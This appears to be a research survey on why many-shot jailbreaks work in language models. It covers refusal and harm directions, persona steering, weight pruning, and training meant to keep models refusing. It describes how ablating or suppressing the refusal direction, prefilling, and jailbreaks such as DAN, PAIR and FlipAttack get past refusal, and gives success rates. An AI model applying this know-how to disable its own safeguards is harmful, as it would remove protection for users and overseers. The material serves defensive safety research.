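Refusal changed gradually as the researchers added or subtracted more of the direction, measured in standard deviations of the model's projections across prompts. In one model, compliance with jailbreak prompts was 48% with no change, 74% after subtracting two standard deviations, and 21% after adding two. The automatic judge overcounts compliance on these prompts, so the true rates are probably lower, but the trend held at every step. A moderate fall in s(N) could therefore produce a moderate rise in harmful answers, even if harmful demonstrations don't eliminate the projection.

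#### Giving one model another's projections

In the experiment most relevant to many-shot research, the researchers set the projection separately for each prompt. They first recorded how often each model complied with each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run mostly complied with the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 across the study's training data sets. The correlation was lower, at 0.811, for models from different pretraining runs on the same data.

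They then edited one model's projection on each prompt to match that of a model from a different pretraining run. They matched the values relative to each model's own mean and spread, and used only the edited model's direction to make the change. If projections determined which jailbreaks worked, the edited model should have complied with the same prompts as the model that supplied the values.

Models from the same run agreed more than models from different runs, and over 12 pairings the edit closed 49% of that gap. In the first three pairings, the correlations rose from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. When the researchers assigned the values to the wrong prompts, the two models agreed less than before the edit, so the effect depended on each prompt's own value.

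This is good evidence that the projection has a causal effect on individual prompts and that other differences matter about as much. It also shows that the restoration test is practical, since that test also sets one projection per prompt. The 49% describes differences between small models on short prompts, whereas many-shot prompts change the activations of a single model, so it does not predict the result of the restoration test.

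The edit succeeded when it started from the last prompt token at layer 13. When it started from the second-to-last token at layer 11, it closed only 3% of the gap, and its effect had opposite signs in different pairings. Yet removing the direction extracted at that second location produced compliance between 90% and 95% in two of the three pretraining runs. A direction that controls refusal when removed throughout the model may therefore be a poor measure of refusal at the location where it was extracted. Researchers usually choose r by the effect of removing and adding it, so a many-shot study that measures s(N) only at r's source location could get a misleading curve.

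### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate inside the model. Steering along a harmfulness direction led models to interpret harmless instructions as harmful. Steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of harm. They also found that a model may judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it.

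*HARC* measures the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction, following Zhao, Huang and colleagues, and the refusal direction at a formatting token after it. Both directions are differences between mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the token position distinguishes them. A many-shot study that uses activations from only the last token of the prompt, as Chen and colleagues' did, can easily confuse the two.

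In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are also easier to separate at a late layer, because they are most alike around layer 12 and least alike between layers 20 and 28. But the standard procedure for selecting r, from Arditi and colleagues, excludes the last fifth of the layers, which includes layer 27 in this model. A study of many-shot prompts should probably measure both directions at a late layer as well as at the layer selected by the standard procedure.

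#### Harm signals during the answer

*HARC* also looked for harm and refusal signals in the model's answers to DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, using directions computed from the first 32 tokens. Each jailbreak had suppressed at least one signal before the answer began, but under DAN and PAIR both signals were strong while the model wrote its harmful answer. Under CodeAttack, they were weaker but still above those of benign answers.

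The study concludes that the model detects harmful content as it writes it, too late to change its answer. The harm result is less surprising than it sounds, because the direction came from a contrast between harmful and benign answers, so any harmful answer is likely to score high on it. The return of the refusal signal is more interesting because it suggests a model can comply even when its activations partly resemble those of a refusal. Zhong and Li's compliant persona, which seems to block refusal in the late layers, would be another example.

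#### Removing refusal leaves harm recognition

A model with no refusal direction can still represent harm. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) compared ordinary chat models with versions whose refusal direction had been deleted from the weights. The main comparison covered models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters from four families. Across all the models, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one along a fitted harm direction 98.2% of the time on average, and deleting the refusal direction changed this rate by at most 0.3 percentage points.

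Llorente-Saguer also compared a harm direction fitted across all the words of a prompt with a refusal direction fitted at the last token. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart, but both distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. This supports treating harm recognition and refusal as separate, but also means "the harm direction" depends on how a researcher extracts it.

#### A problem with punctuation

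Harm directions measured at the last word of an instruction may not always encode harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* computed such a direction for each of 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of them, the final token of the instruction explained at least 97% of the variation in the projections onto it. The direction apparently encoded how instructions end, probably because 84% of the harmful instructions used to find it ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones.

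Llorente-Saguer avoided a similar problem by removing final punctuation from every prompt. Punctuation alone also can't easily explain the steering results of Zhao, Huang and colleagues, because steering changed how models judged the same instructions. Many-shot experiments are partly protected because the final request is identical at every N, so its punctuation can't cause the projection to change. But if the direction mainly encodes punctuation, a projection that stays flat as N increases would be weak evidence of whether the model still detects harm.

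### Whether harm recognition survives many demonstrations

*HARC* did not test many-shot prompts, so its results on three other jailbreaks only suggest how such prompts might work. Harmful demonstrations could suppress refusal but leave harm recognition intact, as DAN does, or suppress both, as CodeAttack does. The first seems more likely because nothing disguises the final request.

A test would measure the projection onto the harm direction at the last token of the final request, and the projection onto r at the tokens that follow. If the harm projection is high at N = 64, the test would also need a control, because attention heads can copy information from the demonstrations into the request's activations. The control would place a harmless final request after the same demonstrations. If the harm projection is also high for that request, it reflects the surrounding text rather than the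 model's assessment of the request.

If s(N) falls while harm recognition stays high for harmful requests only, the demonstrations would have broken the link between recognising harm and refusing the request. This would fit the refusal-direction explanation, but also the explanation that the model has adopted a persona that recognises harm and is indifferent to it. If harm recognition falls first, at earlier layers or smaller values of N, the drop in s(N) may be a consequence of that fall. Restoring r could bring refusal back even if the demonstrations had acted at this earlier stage.

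As a defence against jailbreaks, *HARC* fine-tuned models so that harm recognition and refusal became active together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate over four jailbreaks fell from 43.0% to 9.2%, and the model refused fewer safe requests that look dangerous. CodeAttack's success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0%. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak harm signal under CodeAttack, which gave the training little to connect to refusal. On that reasoning, the method should help against many-shot prompts if the model still recognises the final request as harmful, and much less if it does not.

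## Experiments that change the persona or the weights behind harmful text

A model can stop refusing without anyone editing the refusal direction, r. Zhong and Li steered two models towards a compliant persona, and the models stopped refusing. Other researchers deleted a small set of weights, and the resulting models rarely produced harmful text under most jailbreaks. The weight-deletion experiment is closer to many-shot jailbreaking because it included prompts with up to 256 harmful demonstrations, whereas the steering experiment used single requests with none. However, the weight-deletion results are harder to interpret than they first appear.

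### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li wrote eight system prompts that ask for full, direct answers and eight that ask for refusals, evasions or lectures. They paired each with 15 questions and kept about 200 answers of each kind that GPT-4o judged coherent and true to the instruction. They defined the persona direction as the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token before the answer, and added it at layer 20 while the models answered 313 harmful requests.

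Each answer received one of three labels. A *refusal* contains a phrase such as "I cannot" in its first 500 characters. A *bypass* has no such phrase, and at least one of two automatic judges rates it harmful. All other answers are *degenerate*.

| Intervention | Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | Bypass | Degenerate | Qwen2.5-7B: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 31.9% |
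| Persona added, r added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, r added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 18.8% | 31.3% | 38.3% |
| Persona direction removed at layer 18, persona added at layer 20 | 1.9% | 46.0% | 52.1% | 28.1% |
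| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 44.4% | 54.0% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li describe degenerate answers as typically incoherent or off-topic, but an answer can get this label without being either. Unmodified Qwen has 25.9% of its answers in this group, and an ordinary chat model doesn't write incoherent text that often. Many of those answers are probably coherent and harmless, such as safe advice without a refusal phrase. Under persona steering, both models also answered all 50 harmless test questions coherently. The 56.2% in Llama may therefore include many readable answers with little harmful information. Zhong and Li also stopped every answer at 150 tokens, which leaves little room for detail.

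Steered Llama gave little usable help, whatever the degenerate group contains. Its answers averaged 0.61 on a leakage scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means generic background or warnings. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) also found that prompts with similar refusal rates can differ in harmful compliance. Two partial versions of a role-play prompt had refusal rates of 23.6% and 23.7%, but harmful compliance of 50.5% and 65.8%. A persona intervention could thus match the refusal rate of a many-shot prompt and still produce much less harmful text.

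### Removing the persona direction again

The main evidence that the persona direction causes the loss of refusal is that removing it restores refusal. In the headline result, removing it at layer 20 brought Llama's refusal rate to 96.8%, close to the unmodified model's 97.4%. But Zhong and Li had also added the persona vector at layer 20, immediately before the removal.

Let v be the unit vector along the persona direction and c the amount added. The activation becomes h + cv, whose projection onto v is h·v + c. Removing that component leaves

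h + cv − (h·v + c)v = h − (h·v)v

The added amount c cancels, so the result is the same as removing v from an unsteered model. The condition therefore tests whether the unsteered model needs its own component along v to refuse. It doesn't, since refusals fell by only two out of 313. This is a useful check, but it can't show how an added persona suppresses refusal.

Removal at layer 18 can't undo an addition that happens two layers later, so refusal would have stayed near 1.6% wherever the persona acted. Zhong and Li nevertheless cite this failure, along with the weaker result at layer 24, as evidence that the persona acts in a band of late layers.

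The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative, because the layers in between have processed the added vector. Removal at layer 22 recovered 88% of Llama's lost refusal, and removal at layer 24 recovered 50%. So two layers after the addition, most of the effect still depended on the component along v. After four layers, about half of it had passed into other parts of the activations, which the removal didn't affect. In Qwen, removal at layer 24 recovered only 17%. Removal at layer 22 raised Qwen's refusal rate above that of the unmodified model, but its average leakage score was also higher (0.62 against 0.32), so the removal didn't simply restore normal behavior.

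Any steering vector should become harder to undo as later layers act on it. The decline between layers 22 and 24 shows roughly when this vector takes effect, but does not show that the model normally uses the same direction to control refusal.

The random control adds less evidence than it seems to, because removing a random direction barely changes the activation. In Llama, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of its length. Subtracting a random vector as long as the persona component would be a fairer comparison. Zhong and Li also describe the control as a removal at layer 20, but they list it at layer 22 in their conditions.

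### Whether the persona bypasses the refusal direction

Zhong and Li argue that the persona can't work by cancelling r, because the two directions are nearly perpendicular (a cosine of −0.18 in Llama). The cosine alone doesn't establish this. A step of length 15 along the persona direction would still lower the projection onto r by 2.7. Zhong and Li don't report how far apart harmful and harmless requests are along r, so 2.7 could be most of that gap or only a small part of it.

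Their late additions of r are better evidence. By their listed strengths, the addition at layer 22 was roughly four times as large as the amount of r the persona vector had removed in Llama, and more than twice as large in Qwen. Refusal in Llama returned only to 42.8%, so the drop in projection at layer 20 probably doesn't fully explain the loss of refusal. Refusal in Qwen returned to about its normal rate, which fits a persona that works through r. Neither model refused any of the 50 harmless questions under the same treatment. The steered models must still have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, since the same amount of r was added for both.

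The early additions are much weaker evidence that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal. Adding r at layer 14 barely changed Llama's refusal rate. In this condition, 95.8% of the answers counted as bypasses, but the average leakage score was 0.01, below the unmodified model's 0.05. Most of these answers were probably broken or empty text that one of the judges, Llama Guard, flagged anyway. The early addition also did damage of its own, reducing Llama's refusals from 85.9% to 31.9% when the persona was removed at layer 22. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and base their main claim on the removals.

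The design also largely determines where the persona acts. A vector added at layer 20 can't change how the earlier layers process the prompt, so those layers still compute whatever refusal signal they normally would. Harmful demonstrations are present from the first layer, so a persona they produce could interfere with refusal much earlier. The steering can fairly be described as acting downstream of refusal, but many-shot jailbreaking may not work that way.

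It is also unclear whether the compliant direction represents a character. The system prompts used to derive it contrast answering with refusing, and "answer every question fully" describes a task rule as much as a personality. Zhong and Li showed that directions for eight other traits, including hostility and patience, change the tone of answers in the expected ways, but they did not run that check on the compliant direction.

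In Llama, adding a persona vector almost at right angles to r can eliminate refusal, so a long prompt might also eliminate refusal without changing the projection onto r much. A cleaner test would remove the persona vector's component along r before adding the vector, which in Llama would leave about 98% of its length. If refusal still disappeared and the projection onto r stayed high in the later layers, the case that refusal can be eliminated without suppressing r would be much stronger.

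#### When the prompt creates the persona

Removing one direction may not be enough when the persona comes from the prompt. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports that role-play jailbreaks succeeded 79.5% of the time with a persona direction suppressed, 38.0% with refusal strengthened, and 17.5% with both. Suppressing the persona alone barely helped, and the proposed reason is that the role-play text stays in the context and recreates the character as the model writes.

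Harmful demonstrations also stay in the context, so removing a persona direction would probably work less well against them than against a vector that researchers had added. Researchers could run the same comparisons on many-shot prompts by restoring the projection onto r and removing the persona direction, separately and together, and measuring how much refusal each edit recovers. If either edit alone recovered nearly all of it, the other route would be unlikely to be necessary for suppressing refusal.

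In transformers, the role-play persona direction pointed partly the same way as the refusal direction r, whereas the persona direction Zhong and Li found points slightly against r. Claims about "the persona direction" therefore depend heavily on the prompts used to find it.

### Measuring a change of character

A many-shot experiment needs a measure of character that researchers choose before they see the results. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to get one. The pipeline takes a trait's name and description, generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, and derives a direction called a persona vector from the answers. The main traits studied were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Steering with the evil vector made models talk about unethical acts, so the vector affects behaviour as well as tracking it.

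To test whether persona vectors can measure a trait, Anthropic used system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it. The projection onto the trait's vector, measured before the answer began, predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Anthropic ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same two models in which Chen and colleagues plotted the drift of a harmful request. In both models, a researcher could plot the projection onto a persona vector beside s(N), at the same token and for the same requests.

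Choosing the trait is harder. In most harmful demonstrations, the assistant answers calmly and politely. This might count as evil because of the content, as sycophancy because the assistant goes along with anything, or as neither. If the projection onto the evil vector did not change, that would rule out only one kind of persona change.

There is some evidence that jailbreaks can activate an evil persona. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) found that successful jailbreaks designed to match an evil persona strongly raised the projection onto the evil vector, while failed direct requests stayed near baseline. But the researchers had first fine-tuned the models to have that persona, which in some cases appeared only when a trigger was present. They also compared successes with failures, so the higher projection may partly reflect the success of the attack. The result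 is therefore weak evidence about whether demonstrations would create such a persona in an ordinary model.

#### Distance from the default Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* measures how far a model is from its default character, so it doesn't require choosing a trait. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and averaged the activations from each role's answers. The axis is the model's mean activation as its default character minus the mean over the roles. Consultants and reviewers lie near the default end, and ghosts and bards near the other.

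Conversations can move a model along this axis without any attempt at a jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near their default character when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. The latest user message mattered most. Its meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

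This makes the axis poor at detecting the kind of persona change that many-shot jailbreaking might involve. Many-shot prompts often end with a practical question, and such questions keep models near the default end. The demonstrated assistant also sounds more like a consultant than a ghost. Zhong and Li's compliant direction is nearly perpendicular to such an axis, so a model could become willing to answer anything while its position on the axis hardly changed. A large move away from the default would support the persona explanation, but no movement would be only weak evidence against it.

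Position on the axis affects harmful behaviour, at least under persona-based jailbreaks. These jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked alone. Steering towards the default end made harmful answers much less common. In most cases, the model engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. Refusals increased only slightly, so counting them would have missed most of the benefit.

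The researchers also developed a gentler intervention called *activation capping*, which sets a minimum for the projection onto the axis. If v is now the unit vector along the axis and τ is the minimum, the edit is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, capping raises a projection of 2 to 5 and leaves a projection of 7 unchanged. Capping 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. Capping would be easy to try on many-shot prompts. If it reduced harmful answers while the projection onto r stayed low, a change of character would be contributing to those answers in a way that r doesn't capture.

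One conversation in the study resembles the dilution that Dai and Patel found with harmless demonstrations. A jailbreak told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the projection fell as it answered unethical questions. Ordinary requests for explanations then brought the projection back to its default range. Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, after consistently answering the earlier ones. This is a single example, but it suggests investigating dilution by checking whether harmless demonstrations raise the projection onto the Assistant axis, r, or both. Bigelow and colleagues have combined persona steering with varying numbers of demonstrations, though mainly to model how their effects add up.

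### Deleting the weights behind harmful text

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, investigated what a model needs in order to write a harmful answer once it isn't refusing. They scored each weight W by

score = W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes L by about −W × ∂L/∂W, so a negative score marks a weight that helps produce the answer. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, and deleting it would raise L by about 0.1.

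They averaged the scores over 412 harmful requests and answers, and excluded any weight that was also important for ordinary instructions. They then pruned the most important remaining weights by setting them to zero. These made up only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights. Harmfulness fell sharply under several jailbreaks, while most scores on general tests held up. Pruning the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect.

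#### The many-shot results

Orgad and colleagues also tested the pruned models with many-shot prompts, using 400 HarmBench requests. They scored each answer with the StrongREJECT classifier, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful and specific to the request), and kept the highest score from three attempts at each request. The table gives the averages of these highest scores.

| Demonstrations | Llama-3.1-8B | Pruned | Qwen2.5-14B | Pruned | Qwen2.5-32B | Pruned |
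|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.103 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.003 | 0.136 | 0.018 | 0.145 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.133 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| 8 | 0.136 | 0.078 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.150 | 0.044 |
| 16 | 0.218 | 0.245 | 0.171 | 0.018 | 0.150 | 0.037 |
| 32 | 0.303 | 0.282 | 0.176 | 0.015 | 0.158 | 0.036 |
| 64 | 0.429 | 0.276 | 0.212 | 0.016 | 0.166 | 0.035 |
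| 128 | 0.458 | 0.266 | 0.259 | 0.016 | 0.186 | 0.021 |
| 256 | 0.425 | 0.239 | 0.286 | 0.021 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

Both pruned Qwen models' scores stayed close to zero throughout, while the originals became steadily more harmful. But pruned Llama's score rose from 0.004 with 4 demonstrations to 0.245 with 16, about the same as the original model's, and then levelled off.

The Qwen results show that harmful answers depend on the deleted weights. Orgad and colleagues call this necessity without sufficiency, because the deleted weights can't produce an answer without the rest of the model. But these weights could be necessary for harmful answers even if the demonstrations never act on them.

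Suppose a model gets past refusal on a share g of harmful requests, and its ability to write the answers gives them an average harmfulness of c. The overall score is then g × c. If demonstrations affect only refusal and raise g from 0.1 to 0.4, the score rises from 0.07 to 0.28 when c is 0.7. If pruning reduces c to 0.05, the same change in g raises the score from 0.005 to 0.02, which looks flat. These invented values come close to the first and last scores for Qwen2.5-14B, with and without pruning. The middle of the pruned curve fits less well, since nearly all of its rise came with the first demonstration.

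A flat curve would also result if pruned models kept refusing, so that g stayed near zero. Orgad and colleagues found, however, that some of the pruned models' outputs under many-shot prompts were degenerate or off-topic, and that these counted as successful attacks under a metric based only on refusal phrases. In those cases, the demonstrations had apparently suppressed refusal without producing a harmful answer. Refusal counts and s(N) for the pruned models would show how often this happened.

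#### Refusal as a gate

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal as a gate in front of abilities that remain intact. Pruned models refused even to explain why a request was harmful. In Qwen2.5-14B, such refusals rose from 1% to 99%. When the researchers supplied the opening words of an explanation to get past the refusal, the model could still explain the harm, though less well than before (3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0).

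The gate also seems to occupy a small part of the model. Deleting refusal-related weights in five to seven neighbouring layers removed refusal as effectively as deleting them in every layer. No similarly short range of layers accounted for harmful writing. This fits the refusal-direction explanation well, because demonstrations could open the gate by lowering the projection onto r without changing how the model writes harmful text. It fits equally well with the explanation that a persona opens the gate.

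Pruning affected refusal as well as the writing process. Some of the deleted weights normally suppress refusal, so the pruned models became more cautious. Pruned Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The flat Qwen curves may therefore partly reflect refusal that had become harder to overcome.

This seems especially plausible for Qwen2.5-32B. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in the pruned model and started a harmful answer for it, it scored 0.46 on the HEx-PHI benchmark. With many-shot prompts, it never scored above 0.044. If it could still write harmful text that well on HarmBench, most of the flatness must come from refusal or incoherent output. But similar pruning left a score of only about 0.06 on AdvBench, so its remaining ability may vary a lot between benchmarks.

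Pruned Llama's results show that demonstrations can overcome the deletion. The demonstrations might have repaired the model's ability to write harmful answers, as fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely did. Or they might only have stopped it from refusing, leaving it to use an ability that survived pruning. This is plausible because pruned Llama scored 0.35 on HEx-PHI with refusal disabled and the answer's opening supplied, higher than any of its many-shot scores. The second explanation requires no new learning of harmful content, but it doesn't easily explain why the pruned model matched the original at 16 demonstrations, unless its refusals also disappeared faster.

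Damage to in-context learning could also flatten the curves. The general tests covered knowledge, reasoning, code and instruction following, but none required a model to learn a new pattern from dozens of examples. A fairly easy way to settle this would be to test the pruned Qwen models on a harmless task of that kind.

#### Harmful answers and a malign character

The pruning study also bears on whether harmful compliance comes from a generally malign persona. Orgad and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. Deleting weights linked to emergent misalignment before fine-tuning reduced it, often even when those weights had been identified using a different topic from the one used for fine-tuning. Deleting the weights linked to harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally, and by much less.

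Answering harmful requests and having a malign character thus seem to depend on partly separate weights. This is some evidence against the persona explanation if harmful demonstrations are supposed to work by making the assistant evil. It is weaker evidence against the explanation if the new persona is merely willing to answer anything. The evidence comes from fine-tuning, and examples in a prompt might produce broad misalignment through a different mechanism.

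## Experiments that train models to keep refusing

Training can also test whether harmful demonstrations work only by suppressing the refusal direction, r. If they do, a model that can refuse without r should resist them. Two research teams have trained such models, but neither tested them on many-shot prompts. Ackerman and Panickssery trained a model on many-shot prompts and made it resistant to them, but they did not measure r.

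Even a successful test would not show how refusal failed before the training. In the earlier example, where the log-odds of refusing are s − m, demonstrations could cut refusals to 27% by raising m, the push towards answering, to 5 while the refusal signal s stayed at 4. If training adds a second refusal signal of strength 4, the log-odds become 8 − 5 = 3 and the model refuses 95% of the time, although the demonstrations never weakened the original signal.

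### Refusing without the refusal direction

Adversarial training teaches a model to behave well under attack, and usually requires a search for attacks to train on, which takes a lot of compute. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2024) removes r from the model's activations instead of searching for attacks. The method, ReFAT, recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, because the direction moves as the weights change. With probability one half, ReFAT removes the direction from the activations of harmful requests, and it trains the model to refuse either way. It also trains the model to answer harmless requests helpfully. After training, the model runs without any edits.

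To remove the refusal direction, the training formula subtracts the full difference between the harmful and harmless means, not just a request's own projection. In the two-number model, this would turn the harmful mean (4, 5) into the harmless mean (1, 1). The model being trained therefore has to use other differences between harmful and harmless requests to recognise a harmful one.

The table shows how often three models gave harmful answers when Yu and colleagues set the refusal component to its harmless average. Ordinary refusal training used the same data without removing r.

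| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

In Llama and Mistral, most of the benefit came from removing r during training. In Gemma, ordinary refusal training alone achieved about two thirds of the reduction. ReFAT also helped against jailbreaks that were not used in training. The success rate of PAIR, which rewrites the request automatically, fell from 29.9% to 11.5% in Llama-3-8B, while ordinary refusal training left it at 29.1%. Llama's compliance with safe requests that look dangerous stayed at about 97%.

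Yu and colleagues chose this method because they think most jailbreaks work by removing r. They took prompts from four kinds of successful jailbreak and reset the refusal component to its average for the original harmful requests, which made the attacks largely ineffective. This is a coarser version of the restoration test because it uses one average for every prompt instead of each request's own value. Scores on general tests barely changed under what Yu and colleagues describe as the same edit. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, who found that moving a harmless prompt to the harmful average can make a model refuse it.

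None of the four jailbreaks was a many-shot prompt, and the training examples were at most 512 tokens long. After ReFAT training, some prompts still worked when they pushed Llama to use Italian or slang, perhaps because Yu and colleagues had computed r from ordinary English instructions. Dozens of demonstrations would also put the request in a context very unlike a short instruction, so ReFAT may be weak against them too.

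### Refusing with ten directions removed

A model trained to refuse without one direction may come to depend on another. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tried to prevent this by removing more and more directions. They call ordinary refusal *fail-open*, because the model answers when one part of the mechanism fails. In a *fail-closed* model, the remaining parts would still produce a refusal.

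Each of their ten training rounds has three steps.

1. A gradient search finds a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing. This is the search method of Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. An edit removes this direction and all the earlier ones from the activations of harmful requests, at every layer and token.
3. The model trains to refuse despite the edit, with a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour on harmless requests.

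If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the edit is

h′ = h − QQᵀh

For example, the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) span the first two coordinates, so the edit turns (2, 3, 4) into (0, 0, 4). The model can then use only the third coordinate to refuse.

When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions in Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. They also trained a comparison model by removing only the newest direction in each round. Its rate rose from 0% to 97%, so a model can have several directions that cause refusal without those directions being independent.

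The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was trained under this same edit. Its refusals must depend on something outside the ten directions, and removing another direction might still disable them. When Coalson and Hong removed a refusal direction found by gradient search, the attack success rate was 17.0% for the trained model, compared with 93.0% for the original. Removing the difference-in-means direction gave 0.0%, compared with 92.0%. Training made refusal far more robust, but removing a single direction could still weaken it.

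The model doesn't seem to use all ten directions in normal operation either. The first five were more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, while activity along the last five was close to zero on both. Coalson and Hong suggest that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that no linear direction captures.

#### How jailbreaks affected the new directions

Coalson and Hong measured the first five refusal directions under several jailbreaks. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, weakened all five by 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN, which is also an automated method, weakened the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. Measuring the same directions under many-shot prompts would show whether harmful demonstrations weaken one refusal direction or all of them.

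After training, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models and six jailbreaks. Further tests covered encoded requests, thousands of random variations of a request, and *prefilling*, in which the researchers write the first words of the model's answer. None of the tests used many-shot prompts.

The prefilling result gives reason to doubt that the method would stop many-shot jailbreaking in every model. When the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer were prefilled, the trained Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, while both Gemma-2 models and Qwen2.5-14B did so at most 5.5% of the time. Demonstrations can make a compliant opening more likely, although they don't supply it directly. If they work this way in Llama-3-8B, the extra directions may provide little protection.

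#### A jailbreak that does act through the direction

One experiment gives good evidence that a prompt can work mainly by suppressing the refusal direction. Coalson and Hong tested a Gemma-2-9B model trained with other researchers' method to recover from harmful openings. FlipAttack, which disguises a request by reordering its words, succeeded against this model 82.0% of the time and reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring this activation while the model wrote its answer reduced the success rate to 0.0%, whereas a random vector of the same length reduced it only to 80.0%.

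This experiment includes the random control that the restoration test needs, and the difference is very large. However, it covers only one attack on one model, and harmful demonstrations, unlike FlipAttack, leave the final request easy to read. FlipAttack seems to work through r, yet even after training it still succeeded 21.5% of the time against the fail-closed version of Gemma-2-9B. So if a few many-shot prompts worked on such a model, that would not rule out the refusal-direction explanation.

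#### Varied refusals

The wording of the training data may also affect how many directions refusal depends on. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model and linked fragile refusal to training answers that repeatedly begin the same way. Such answers concentrate the training updates in a few directions, while more varied openings can spread the updates out and make refusal harder to remove by ablation. Varying the openings could be an easy way to get some of the redundancy that fail-closed training is meant to produce, though the evidence comes from a case study of a small model.

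### Resisting demonstrations while depending on one direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) searched for limited changes to four layers' activations that made harmful answers most likely, then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. The full method also changed the vectors that represent the input tokens. *Latent adversarial training* does not target a known refusal direction.

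The tests included many-shot prompts combined with GCG. Refusal training alone reduced this attack's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 16.5% to 3.3%, and the full method, which also perturbs activations, reduced it to 0.0%. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require perturbing activations. Because the attack also used GCG, these figures don't isolate the effect of the demonstrations.

Other researchers later removed r from versions of Llama-3-8B trained this way. The table combines their results with those for the two methods that train models to refuse without r. The rates are comparable only within a column, because the papers used different requests and judges.

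| Training of Llama-3-8B | r removed (Yu and colleagues) | r removed (Coalson and Hong) | Many-shot with GCG (Sheshadri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 53.3% | 92.0% | 16.5% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fail-closed | Not tested | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Latent adversarial | 45.0% | 51.5% | 0.0% |

A model can apparently resist many-shot prompts while still depending heavily on one refusal direction, so resistance probably doesn't require independent ways of refusing. This is consistent with the refusal-direction explanation, because latent adversarial training may have made r harder for a prompt to suppress. Measuring s(N) before and after the training would show whether it did.

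### Training on many-shot prompts

Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts with 8 to 65 demonstrations in which the assistant either helped with harmful requests or insulted the user. Each of these prompts ended with the desired answer, either a refusal or a polite reply, and they trained the model only on that answer. The other examples were ordinary conversations and a small set of number-sequence puzzles.

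They also tested removing role tags, the special markers that separate a user's text from the assistant's. A company that runs a model can strip these tags from user input so that demonstrations no longer look exactly like earlier turns of a real conversation. Half of the many-shot training prompts used invented labels in place of the tags, to simulate attackers who make up their own.

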